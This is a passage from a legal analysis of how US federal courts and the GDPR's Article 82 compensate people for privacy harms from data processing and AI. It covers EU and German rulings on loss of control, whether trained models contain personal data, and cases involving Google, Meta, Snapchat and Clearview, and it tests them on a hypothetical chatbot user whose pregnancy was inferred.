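- In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its owner Match over users' photos that had allegedly gone to an AI company without notice or a way to opt out. The settlement bars them from misrepresenting how they use personal information. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the case as traditional deception law and not an attempt to stretch it around AI.
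- It also took action over advertising services that falsely claimed to use AI to listen to people's conversations. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* covers the three resulting orders. The companies got into trouble for pretending to invade people's privacy.

The FTC also continues to act on data retention. In June 2026, after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, it ordered an education technology company to delete data the company did not need and to limit what it kept in future, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). In September 2025, the FTC demanded information from the makers of companion chatbots about what data they collect and how long they keep it. WilmerHale noted that these inquiries had not yet led to sweeping public enforcement.

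A chatbot company therefore still runs a real risk if it breaks a promise about personal data, but a company that promises little and infers a great deal about people has less to fear from the FTC than it did in 2024.

### Bills in Congress

In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without their express prior consent, including to train AI. They could recover the greatest of their actual losses, three times the company's profits from the use, and $1,000. Companies could not use their terms of service to force these claims into arbitration. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have gone further. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends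 in early January 2027.

The $1,000 would not satisfy Article III's requirement of a concrete injury. For the law to help people who can't show one, Congress would have to leave state courts open to them and, after *Fausett*, say expressly who may sue.

Other proposals, including the House Republicans' SECURE Data Act, could close the state courts to some of these claims by replacing state privacy laws. In 2024 a bipartisan draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have overridden most state privacy laws but given consumers a new federal right to sue in return. A House committee cancelled its meeting to consider the bill. If Congress overrode BIPA without creating a federal right to sue, a boy in Alexander Rosenbach's position would have to rely on a regulator to act over his thumbprint.

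## What must a person prove to be compensated under the GDPR?

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who "has suffered material or non-material damage" because of an infringement of the regulation. The Court of Justice interprets this to mean that a claimant can be compensated only if there was an infringement, the claimant suffered damage, and the infringement caused the damage.

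The claimant normally has to prove all three, but some rules make this easier. If she complains of poor security, the company has to show that its security was adequate. If an infringement has caused damage, the company escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If several companies share responsibility for damage from the same processing, each owes her the full amount, so she doesn't have to work out how much of the harm each one caused.

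The regulation doesn't define non-material damage, so judges look to the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purposes. Under recital 146, they should interpret damage broadly and give "full and effective compensation". Recital 85 lists kinds of damage a data breach can cause, including identity theft, financial loss, a damaged reputation and "loss of control over their personal data". Most of the disagreement about Article 82 concerns loss of control, because almost every leak involves some.

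### No automatic payment and no minimum

The Court's first ruling on these questions, *Österreichische Post* (2023), concerned an inference about a man's politics. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, so that parties could target their advertising. It had linked the man to a particular party but had not passed this on to anyone. He was offended when he found out, and claimed €1,000 for his upset, his loss of confidence in the company and a feeling of exposure.

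The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, since Article 82 lists damage as a condition separate from the infringement. But it also held that Austria could not require him to show that his upset had reached a certain level of seriousness. The regulation contains no such threshold, and if each country set its own, protection would vary by country. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether he had suffered damage. It did not rule out his claim just because the inference had stayed inside the company, and that helps Ana with the inference in her profile.

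The Court confirmed later in 2023 that even very minor damage qualifies. In *Gemeinde Ummendorf*, a German town had posted a court judgment on its website for about three days with the names and address of people involved. Those people could be compensated for so short an exposure, but only if they showed that it had consequences for them beyond the breach itself.

National courts have sometimes skipped that step. Wery (2026), in *Violation du RGPD : pas de dommages-intérêts sans preuve d'un préjudice concret*, describes a dispute between the French bank Natixis and an employee it had dismissed. The bank had tested staff with fake phishing emails, and he had deliberately clicked on the links six times. An appeal court found that the bank had collected this evidence in breach of the GDPR. The court admitted the evidence anyway, but awarded him €5,000, reasoning that the breach had "necessarily"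 harmed him. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the award, holding that he had to prove concrete damage.

### Fear of what might happen

In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about more than six million people. One of those people sued the agency for about €510. Nobody had misused her data, but she feared that somebody would, and that she might be blackmailed, assaulted or kidnapped. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can be damage in itself. The judge must check that the fear is well founded, given what happened and who the claimant is.

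In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), staff at a German electronics shop gave a customer's purchase and loan papers, which showed his income and bank details, to another customer who had jumped the queue. Staff got the papers back within about half an hour, and the other customer had not read them. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation.

In *PS (Incorrect address)*, a tax adviser sent two clients' tax return to their old home, and the new occupants opened the envelope. The clients could not establish that anyone had read the return. The Court said they didn't have to, provided they proved, rather than just claimed, that they were afraid and that the fear had negative consequences for them.

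Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, likewise held in *Urteil VI ZR 186/22* (2025) that a purely hypothetical risk does not entitle a person to compensation. The stranger in Ana's case read what the chatbot showed him, unlike the customer in the shop. But he did nothing with it and has no obvious reason to, so Ana would find it hard to show a well-founded fear of misuse. She would do better to rely on a different kind of damage.

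### Loss of control and hurt feelings

In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), Bulgaria's commercial register had published a company document online that included a partner's identity card details, home address and signature, although the law did not require it to publish them. The register refused her request to remove them. The Court of Justice held that a temporary loss of control over her data could be enough for compensation, even if nobody had misused it. She still had to show that she had suffered damage, however small, but not that it had any further tangible consequences.

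The leak in *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) reached only one person. An employee of a German bank mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew the applicant. The recipient contacted him to ask whether he was looking for a job. The applicant was embarrassed that an acquaintance in his line of work knew he had failed to get the salary he wanted.

The Court held that feelings such as fear or annoyance count as non-material damage if the claimant shows that he has them, "with their negative consequences", because of the breach. It did not exclude feelings that are part of ordinary life. This ruling is probably the most useful for Ana's complaint about the stranger, since the company's mistake also exposed her secret to one unintended reader. But her reader doesn't know her, so a judge might expect her to be less embarrassed.

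*GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) reports that the Court in *Quirin* also ruled out awarding more because the company had been particularly careless, since Article 82 exists to compensate and not to deter or punish. The Court also ruled that judges cannot award less because the claimant has obtained an injunction. A court order against future leaks does not compensate for distress a person has already felt.

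### Is loss of control the damage or its cause?

These rulings are hard to reconcile because judges may not presume damage from a breach, yet the mere loss of control over data counts as damage, and many breaches involve little else. A claimant clearly has to prove something more than the breach, but lawyers disagree about what that is.

On one reading, loss of control is itself damage, so Ana would be entitled to some compensation if she proved that she had lost control of the information that she was pregnant. On the other reading, loss of control only causes damage, and she would also have to prove what it did to her, for instance that she lay awake wondering who else knew. The choice matters most to people who have lost control of their data but can't show that they felt much about it, which probably describes most people in a large leak.

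The Bundesgerichtshof chose the first reading in November 2024. The case concerned data about some 533 million Facebook users in 106 countries that appeared online in April 2021. Unknown people had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's friend-finding tool, which matched the numbers to accounts, and had copied the public details from those accounts. A trial court in Bonn awarded one user €250, as Compliance's *BGH senkt Hürden für Schadensersatz bei Datenleck* (2024) recounts, but an appeal court rejected his claim. The Bundesgerichtshof held that losing control of the data was itself damage, even without misuse or proof of anxiety.

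The same court defended this position in November 2025 in a case about a music streaming service that had used a contractor to process its users' data. When the contract ended in December 2019, the contractor promised to delete everything but moved the data to a test system instead. The service did not get confirmation that the data were gone until February 2023. By then someone had been offering the users' names and email addresses for sale on the dark web for months. One user sued, saying he worried about identity theft and spam. Two courts in Dresden rejected his claim for lack of damage.

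The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to Dresden. It didn't strictly need to settle the dispute about loss of control, because the data had been put up for sale and the claimant also relied on his fears. But it examined the Court of Justice's wording at length and admitted that the wording was inconsistent. According to Allnutt and Becker, in the English and French versions of some judgments, loss of control can "cause" damage. German versions vary, and one refers to people who "suffer" damage as a result of a short loss of control. All of this favours the second reading.

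The German judges had four main reasons for preferring the first:

- The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that EU legislators meant damage to include the "mere" loss of control.
- Some of its judgments use "constitute" instead of "cause".
- If loss of control were only a cause, there would have to be some further damage that comes after it but before any tangible consequence. The judges could not see what this intermediate damage would be.
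- The regulation aims at a high level of protection, and recital 146 calls for a broad concept of damage.

Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), written from the point of view of companies facing such claims, argues that the judges misread the case law. It cites *Quirin*, where the Court of Justice described fear and annoyance as feelings "caused by a loss of control". That partly answers the third argument, since a person can be afraid or annoyed after losing control of her data and before anyone uses it. But the Court in *Quirin* was deciding whether feelings count, and its ruling that they do does not rule out that loss of control might count without them.

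The next ruling, *Brillen Rottler* in March 2026, leans towards the German position. The Court held that non-material damage "encompasses the loss of control" over personal data, but that the claimant must have "actually suffered such damage". Both sides can cite that last phrase. If "such damage" means the loss of control, the claimant only has to prove that she lost control. If it means an effect on her, she has to prove that effect. Allnutt and Becker think the ruling can be read as affirming the Bundesgerichtshof, and the first interpretation fits the grammar better.

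A more serious difficulty for the German approach is that *Brillen Rottler* also requires the damage to be different from the infringement. This is easy to apply when the two are separate events. The streaming service, for example, broke the rules by failing to check that its contractor had deleted the data, and users lost control when somebody stole it. A company can also break the regulation without anyone losing control of their data, for instance by keeping poor internal records of its processing. But when a company misuses data itself, the infringement and the loss of control may be the same event. Clyde & Co points out that a company attacked by hackers could then be worse off than one that deliberately misused its customers' data.

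The company broke the regulation by inferring that Ana was pregnant and storing that inference. If she claims loss of control over that information as her damage, the company can reply that she has only described the breach again. She could answer that the breach was processing health data without her consent, and the damage is that she no longer decides who knows about her pregnancy. A judge might accept this, but she would be safer if she could also prove distress. Allnutt and Becker think a claimant will arguably have to show that a third party gained access to the data. Ana could show that for the exposure but not for the stored inference.

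A court in Erfurt had asked the Court of Justice whether a brief loss of control constitutes damage. The case could have settled the matter, but the referral was withdrawn in February 2026. German trial judges don't have to follow the Bundesgerichtshof in other cases, and some have not. Clyde & Co cites a court in Bremen that rejected a claim even though both sides agreed that the claimant's data was on the dark web. The claimant had not explained what his loss of control consisted of or how it had harmed him.

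### Linking the damage to the breach

The Dresden appeal court had also relied on a website that lets people check whether their email address has appeared in known leaks. The streaming user's address had appeared in earlier leaks, so the court thought it impossible to tell which leak had led to his spam.

The Bundesgerichtshof held that earlier leaks of the claimant's data did not defeat his claim. Each theft of the data worsens the loss of control and increases the risk of misuse, because the data may reach new people. Earlier leaks could reduce his compensation but not eliminate it. The court did not change its view because everyone gets spam or because he had kept the same email address.

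Clyde & Co objects that nobody can lose control of the same data twice, and that the claimant should have to prove he still had control when the latest leak happened. This objection is persuasive for an email address that has been circulating among criminals for years, but weaker if the new leak connects the address to other information. A leak from a streaming service can connect it to a name and a gender, and a leak from a chatbot could connect it to a pregnancy. The German rule also partly avoids the strange result that companies have less to fear from leaking a person's data if others have already leaked it. It doesn't fully avoid this because judges can still reduce the award to account for each earlier leak.

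A claimant who blames a leak for spam, however, has to connect the particular messages to that leak, and someone whose address has leaked several times usually can't. The claimant in the streaming case didn't have to trace any emails, because he could rely instead on the publication of his data and his fear of what might happen next.

### Claims that people provoke

In *Brillen Rottler*, an optician accused a newsletter subscriber of requesting his data only to claim compensation. The Court of Justice held that a company may refuse even a person's first request if the company proves that he made the request to create a claim and not to check how it was using his data. A court can consider public reports that he has made many similar claims, but the company also needs other evidence, such as how soon he made the request after handing over data he had no obligation to provide.

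The Court also ruled that a person can suffer non-material damage from uncertainty about whether a company has processed his data. This could matter to people who can't find out what an AI system holds about them. But the subscriber gets no damages if he handed over his data to manufacture a claim. The Court left it to the local court in Arnsberg to decide whether the optician had proved its accusation.

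The Bundesgerichtshof had already sent the Court of Justice a more extreme case involving Google Fonts, a free collection of typefaces for websites. Unless a site's operator changes the settings, a visitor's browser fetches the typefaces from Google, and Google in the United States receives the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. One man used a program to find websites set up this way and a second program to visit each one on his behalf, so that the site sent his IP address to Google.

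His lawyer wrote to the operators, alleged a breach of the GDPR and offered to drop the matter for €170. The lawyer and his client sent more than 100,000 such letters, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss VI ZR 258/24* (2025), and would have collected over €17 million if everyone had paid. One operator paid, read about the scheme in the press and sued to get his money back.

A regional court in Hanover ordered the man and his lawyer to repay the €170. It reasoned that damage means an involuntary loss, whereas this man had sent his software to the websites knowing what would happen to his IP address. The court considered it unlikely that someone who arranged more than 100,000 transmissions of his own data would be afraid of them. It also thought that the IP address wasn't personal data here, because Google had no legal means of finding out whose it was.

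In August 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof asked the Court of Justice three questions. The first was when an IP address counts as personal data if a website passes it to someone else. The second was whether a person can suffer non-material damage from a breach that he provoked deliberately, solely to document it and make a claim, and whether it matters that he did so automatically and on a large scale. The third was whether a court can reject such a claim as an abuse of rights, and in particular whether it can do so only if money was the claimant's sole motive. The Hanover court had found that money was plainly the claimant's main motive, but could not rule out that he also wanted to alert website operators to the privacy problem.

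The Court has since answered much of the second question in *Brillen Rottler*, holding that a claimant who deliberately causes his own loss of control breaks the causal link. The rest is still before the Court in a referral registered as Case C-654/25, according to PPC Land's *German court asks EU to clarify IP address data protection rules*. An Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, considers it an abuse to pursue a claim mainly for financial reasons, as Heute's *Google Fonts* (2026) reported in November. The Court often follows such advice but doesn't have to, and it does not appear to have ruled yet.

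If the Court adopts that test, it will need to word it carefully, because almost anyone who claims compensation wants money, including people who suffered a leak they did nothing to cause. The man with the laptop differs because he arranged the breach himself, by visiting websites he would not otherwise have visited.

### What claimants receive

The Court of Justice leaves the amount of compensation to national judges. They must compensate all the damage, but small damage can justify a small sum. In a 2024 case about a Latvian journalist imitated in a public agency's video, the Court accepted that an apology could be enough if it fully made up for the harm.

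In the Facebook scraping case, the Bundesgerichtshof suggested about €100 for the loss of control alone. It told judges to consider how sensitive the data was, how many people could see it, for how long, and whether the person could regain control. A user whose phone number has leaked can change it, and the trouble of doing so helps judges roughly estimate the loss. Someone who proves psychological harm beyond ordinary annoyance can get more. On these criteria, the sensitivity of Ana's pregnancy and her inability to change that fact strengthen her claim over the stranger, although only one outsider saw it.

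A woman whose phone company had reported a disputed debt to Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, asked for €6,000 and received €500. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld the award in January 2025. It makes sense for this award to be higher than one for an exposed phone number, because a report to Schufa can lead lenders to think that someone doesn't pay her debts, which is more damaging. In *Urteil VI ZR 67/23* (May 2025), the same court considered what a claimant must set out to show non-material damage from such a report, and set aside part of an appeal ruling that the claimant had challenged.

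Thomas Bindl won €400 from the European Commission in *Bindl v Commission* (2025). He had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission website to register for an event, and the site sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without the required safeguards. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, found that this had left him uncertain about what was happening to his data. He sued under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which has similar rules on compensation. He had asked for €400 for the transfer, so the award doesn't show what amount the judges would have chosen.

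The rest of Bindl's claim failed. He received none of the €800 he sought for the Commission's handling of his request for access to his data, because he had not shown that the handling harmed him. His complaint that his data had gone to Amazon servers in the United States failed because in one instance the data had gone to a server in Munich, and in another he had caused the transfer himself by making his computer appear to be in the United States.

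Larger awards have come from cases about Meta's Business Tools, code that other companies put in their websites and apps and that reports visitors' activity to Meta. According to *OLG Hamm* (Albrecht, 2026), an appeal court in Hamm found in September 2026 that Meta had no legal basis for collecting data through some of these tools and awarded €750. Other German appeal courts reportedly awarded up to €2,000 in cases about the tools in 2026.

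These awards are higher than €100 partly because Meta's tools can follow a person from a pharmacy's website to a news site to a dating app over years, whereas the Facebook scrapers took a phone number and some public profile details. The person may never learn which pages Meta's tools recorded. The Court of Justice observed in a 2023 competition case that Meta's data collection could make users feel that their private lives were under continuous surveillance. A claimant can therefore point to a recognisable effect on her even if she can't name any page that was recorded.

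German courts also differ over how much compensation to award for such tracking. An appeal court in Munich considered €250 appropriate for a loss of control through third-party tools in *Endurteil v. 18.12.2025* (2025). A trial court in Leipzig had awarded a Facebook user €5,000 over Meta's tools in July 2025, partly because it wanted private lawsuits to help enforce the GDPR. That reasoning became harder to defend two months later, when *Quirin* confirmed that compensation may not serve as a deterrent.

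Nobody has settled how to apply these rules to a very large leak. In August 2026, after hackers stole data about 1.2 million people from Latvia's road traffic agency, the Court of Justice judge Ineta Ziemele said on television that all of them were entitled to compensation without waiting for misuse. According to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026), she reasoned that names and identity numbers are part of who people are, so the theft had already harmed them. Her comments are not a ruling, and under the Court's case law each person would still have to prove damage. Ziemele thought the responsible institutions should work out how to pay, instead of leaving it to individual residents. If each person received €100, the institutions would owe €120 million.

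## How do the two systems judge the same AI conduct?

Article 82 provides compensation only for an infringement, and a company can infringe the GDPR only by processing personal data. Whether Ana's company did so depends on the legal status of the guess about her pregnancy and of any model the company later trained on her messages.

### A deduction about health is health data

A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can usually infer from it whether the official is gay. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data. The GDPR restricts processing data "revealing" certain facts, and the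 Court reasoned that data can reveal a fact indirectly, through "comparison or deduction".

In that ruling, a reader could deduce something from the data. Ana's company made the deduction itself and recorded it, so her case is easier. Two later rulings also weaken the company's likely defences. In the 2023 competition case about Meta, the Court held that the ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. The entry in Ana's profile would therefore probably count as health data even if she had been asking about cheese for her sister.

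A rule this broad is hard to apply to AI training. The Court has also held that if a company collects a set of data all at once and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Taken literally, that ruling covers almost any collection of web pages large enough to train a language model.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The entry in Ana's profile is an ordinary database record, and nobody disputes that the GDPR applies to it. European regulators have disagreed about whether the GDPR also applies to the model's parameters.

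Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI, argued in its *Discussion Paper* (2024) that language models store no personal data. A model splits text into tokens, which are fragments usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the model's numbers so that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü". In the regulator's view, neither the fragments nor the numbers are about anyone. The Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and exam scripts as personal data, but those point to a particular car or candidate.

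The Hamburg regulator accepted that researchers had made some models reproduce training data. But a means of identification counts under the law only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort, and the regulator thought these attacks might fail on both grounds. An attacker needs expertise and money, and usually the original training data to check whether the output is real or invented.

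Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Board answered that some models may, but not all do. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even when a machine has encoded it in a form nobody can read.

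For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely, taking into account every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- somebody obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

The Board expects companies to document this, and authorities to check each model separately. Some models can never pass, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings.

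The Board's argument about fragments is stronger. A photograph on a disk is also stored as numbers, and what matters is whether someone can recover the picture. Hamburg answered that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all of its training data. But a person whose address a model outputs doesn't care that the rest of the training set can't be recovered. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats memorised personal data as a possible reason to regard the model itself as personal data, and notes that publishing data does not remove its legal protection.

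Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, though it applies less to a published model, which anyone can download and examine. The person concerned also has less need for the training data. Ana, for example, can recognise her own phone number without it. It would be harder for her to tell whether the model had memorised her pregnancy. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves very little, because it could be a guess.

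Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on the premise that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Judges in copyright cases have disagreed on a similar question. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a London judge held that an image generator's parameters were not a copy of its training images. The EDPB's opinion guides the authorities but does not bind judges, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

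The answer decides which rights Ana has. If the model holds no personal data, as Hamburg believes, she can ask the company to correct or erase data in its inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. If the model does hold her data, then running it is also processing, and unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB would decide that case by case. A second company that deploys the model should check how the developer built it. But if the developer really has made the model anonymous, the EDPB thinks its unlawful origins should not affect its later use, which is close to Hamburg's position. Both regulators agree that training on personal data has to comply with the GDPR.

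None of this establishes damage. KC and colleagues take a middle position. They treat memorising personal data as processing that needs a legal justification, and they consider the harm more serious as the information becomes easier to reach or moves into a new setting. They note that an attacker can sometimes learn that a person's record was in the training set without recovering the record. If the model was built from one hospital's files, this is enough to reveal that the person was a patient there. On their account, Ana's privacy could be violated as soon as training ended, even if she had not yet suffered much injury.

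### False output about real people

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had killed two of his sons and been jailed for 21 years (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). The privacy campaign group noyb took his case to Norway's regulator, and its *Complaint* (2025) argues that OpenAI broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

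Holmen wanted the regulator to fine OpenAI. The accuracy rule doesn't depend on whether anyone else saw the answer or believed it, but a claim for compensation would, at least in part. Holmen said he was frightened that somebody could read the answer and believe it, and under Article 82 he would have to show that this fear was well founded. The regulator couldn't award him compensation, because only courts can.

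An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, was about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the information, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT has since stopped telling the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its new ability to search the web. The model might still produce the false story without search results.

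Mark Walters, an American radio host with a similar complaint, lost his case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court, which ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the answer or published it, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. The judge also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and had warned users about errors. Standing was not an issue because the case was in state court, but the lack of consequences still counted against Walters.

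### Training on posts and using what people tell a chatbot

In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the appeal court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram profiles. Meta relied on its "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, and gave users a few more days to object. The court found no breach of the GDPR and refused the injunction, and the ruling is final, according to Loschelder (2025). On that reasoning, Meta committed no violation by training its model on a Facebook user's public posts, so there is no need to ask whether the user was injured.

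The trial court in the same city treated private conversations with a chatbot differently. Snapchat, which admits users from the age of 13, includes a chatbot called My AI, based on ChatGPT. Before first using it, people had to confirm a notice that Snap could use what they told the chatbot to improve its products and personalise their experience, including advertisements. A federation of German consumer groups sued, and in *33 O 120/24* (2026) the Landgericht Köln ordered Snap's British subsidiary to stop using the chatbot's data for advertising in this way, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

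Snap argued that it had a legitimate interest and processed no sensitive data. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes the judges' reasons for rejecting this argument. The chatbot invited users to ask it all kinds of questions, which encouraged them to reveal personal matters. A page deep in Snap's privacy hub advised against sharing anything sensitive, but this was only advice, and most users would never see it. A company that processes sensitive data can't rely on legitimate interests and generally needs explicit consent.

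This reasoning would help Ana. Her company's best excuse is that she typed the messages herself, but the Cologne judges held that volunteering sensitive information to a chatbot is not consent to its use. The reasoning may be too broad, though. If every conversation that could touch on health needs explicit consent, most general chatbots have a legal problem, whatever they do with the data. The ruling was not yet final in October (Hesse, 2026, *Landgericht Köln*), and a higher court may narrow it.

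The Cologne case differs from *Thele*, the American suit over Gemini in Gmail, mostly in what each plaintiff had to show. Thele had to establish an injury of his own, and he lost because he couldn't say which of his messages Gemini had read. German law lets a consumer federation ask for an injunction without presenting an injured user, so the Cologne judges could reason from how My AI worked and who used it.

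Users received nothing from the Snapchat judgment. The only payment was €242.99 to the federation for the cost of its warning letter. Italy's regulator fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, but a fine doesn't go to users either.

No European court appears to have awarded damages under Article 82 for a generative AI model's training, inferences or output. The German awards over Meta's tracking tools were for collecting data. A closer precedent for inferences is a 2019 Austrian case, in which a trial court awarded a man €800 because the postal company had used an older kind of software to estimate his political leanings. An appeal court overturned the award the next year because he had not proven damage.

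Part of the explanation is who brings these cases. Consumer groups want orders that change a product for everybody, and noyb mostly complains to regulators. A single user would be suing for perhaps €100 over a system whose workings she can't examine.

### Two hospitals that gave patient records to Google

In 2017 the University of Chicago's hospital gave Google several years of patient records so that the two could develop software to predict patients' medical needs. The hospital had removed names, but a patient, Matt Dinerstein, said it had left in the dates of treatment and doctors' notes. He argued that Google could match these dates to the location data it held from his phone. Google had promised in its contract with the university not to identify anyone.

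In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), the Seventh Circuit held that Dinerstein had no standing. He hadn't alleged that Google had tried to identify him or meant to, so his fear of being identified depended on Google deciding to break its promise. The court also held that a broken promise by the hospital was not enough by itself to give him standing. It rejected his arguments that he was injured because he had paid for privacy he did not get and because the hospital had taken something of value from him.

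In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company, DeepMind, records that identified about 1.6 million patients. The records were for Streams, an app that alerted doctors to kidney injuries but didn't itself use AI. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, and it didn't have to show that the transfer had hurt any patient.

Andrew Prismall then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and English judges may take account of new rulings by the Court of Justice but don't have to follow them. Prismall sued under an English claim called misuse of private information, rather than either version of the GDPR, because of what the UK Supreme Court had decided about data protection claims in *Lloyd v Google* (2021).

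Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, had sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had secretly tracked through the Safari browser in 2011 and 2012. He suggested £750 each, about £3 billion in total, for their loss of control over their data. English procedure allows one person to represent others without their permission if they all have the "same interest". To fit this rule, Lloyd left out of his claim anything particular to each user, such as how much Google had tracked them and whether it upset them.

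The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 entitled people to compensation for a breach only if it had caused financial loss or distress, and that loss of control did not qualify on its own. Judges would also have to know what had happened to each user before they could calculate compensation. The ruling interprets a statute older than the GDPR, so it doesn't settle whether loss of control counts under the UK's current law.

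English courts award damages for loss of control itself in claims for misuse of private information, but in *Prismall v Google* (2024) the Court of Appeal held that such a claim, brought on behalf of 1.6 million patients, failed on the "same interest" rule. If Prismall left out individual circumstances, he could recover for each patient only what the patient with the weakest claim could recover. Some patients' records might contain little more than the fact of a visit, and some patients had spoken publicly about their own illnesses. A patient with both features would probably recover nothing, so the claim failed for everyone.

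The American and English cases reached the same result for different reasons. Dinerstein lost because nobody had identified him. Prismall lost because he sued on behalf of everybody at once, even though DeepMind had received identifiable records. An English patient who sued alone, with evidence of what was in her file and how she felt about the transfer, would avoid that problem. But she would have to fund a case against Google for what might be a small award.

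Dinerstein would not necessarily have done better in the EU. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data when the recipient has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. Before considering damage, a European court would therefore ask whether Google could match his records to his phone, because that decides whether the GDPR covers Google's copy. The same disputed fact decides whether he has standing in Chicago.

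English law has since become more generous to people who fear misuse of their data. A pension administrator posted the annual statements of hundreds of current and former Sussex police officers to old addresses. Only 14 could show that someone had opened the envelope, and a High Court judge threw out the other claims. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal revived them. It held that sending the statements to the wrong place was enough for an infringement, and that claimants can recover damages for fear of misuse without proving that a third party read anything or that the harm reached a threshold of seriousness. But the fear must be well founded, and the judges left the lower court to decide whether each officer's fear was. They chose to follow the Court of Justice here, although they were free not to.

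A police officer has reason to worry about who knows where he lives and how much he earns. The stranger in Ana's case is a less obvious threat. In an American federal court, the officers whose envelopes were never opened would resemble the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case, except that the officers knew about the mistake and worried about it.

### Clearview AI on two continents

Clearview AI built its face search tool from photographs of Americans and Europeans. The American lawsuits over the tool relied heavily on BIPA, and the federal cases ended up before one judge in Chicago.

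Clearview could not afford to pay what it might have owed. Under a settlement that the judge approved in March 2025, the class instead receives the value of a 23% stake in the company, which the parties estimated at about $52 million. The class gets paid if Clearview goes public, is sold or is liquidated, or it can demand a share of Clearview's revenue instead. More than twenty state attorneys general objected that the deal did not stop the conduct that people had sued over. The deal also gives the people in Clearview's database more money if the company does well. Clearview had already agreed to some restrictions in 2022, including a ban on selling the database to most private companies, to settle a state court suit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

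European regulators did not need to find anybody whom Clearview had injured. They decided that it had no legal ground for processing people's faces.

| Authority | Penalty | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |
| United Kingdom | about £7.5 million | 2022 |

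Clearview does not appear to have paid any of these fines. It has no office in the EU and says the GDPR does not apply to it. In Britain, it persuaded a tribunal in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against them in Austria in 2025.

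The difference in results comes mainly from geography, so it doesn't show that American law works and European law doesn't. A Chicago judge can enforce a judgment against a company based in New York, while an Italian regulator has no company assets within reach to seize. A European order would be easier to enforce against a company with offices and paying customers in Europe. In the United States, most of the pressure came from a single state's statute, BIPA. Without it, people would have had to argue that collecting their public photographs resembled some traditional wrong, and a federal judge might well have disagreed.

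### Ana's inference, retention and exposure compared

For the United States, the next table assumes that a federal statute forbids what the company did and lets Ana sue for damages. For Europe, it assumes that she never gave explicit consent and that no other exception applies. Each cell gives the likely result and the fact that decides it.

| What the company did | US federal court | Article 82 of the GDPR |
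|---|---|---|
| Inferred the pregnancy | Probably dismissed, though untested. The company worked it out from messages she had sent it herself. | Possible small award. She can prove that finding out distressed her. |
| Kept the inference in her profile | Probably dismissed. The record never left the company's files. | Possible small award, but no more certain. No outsider saw the record, so she needs evidence of its effect on her. |
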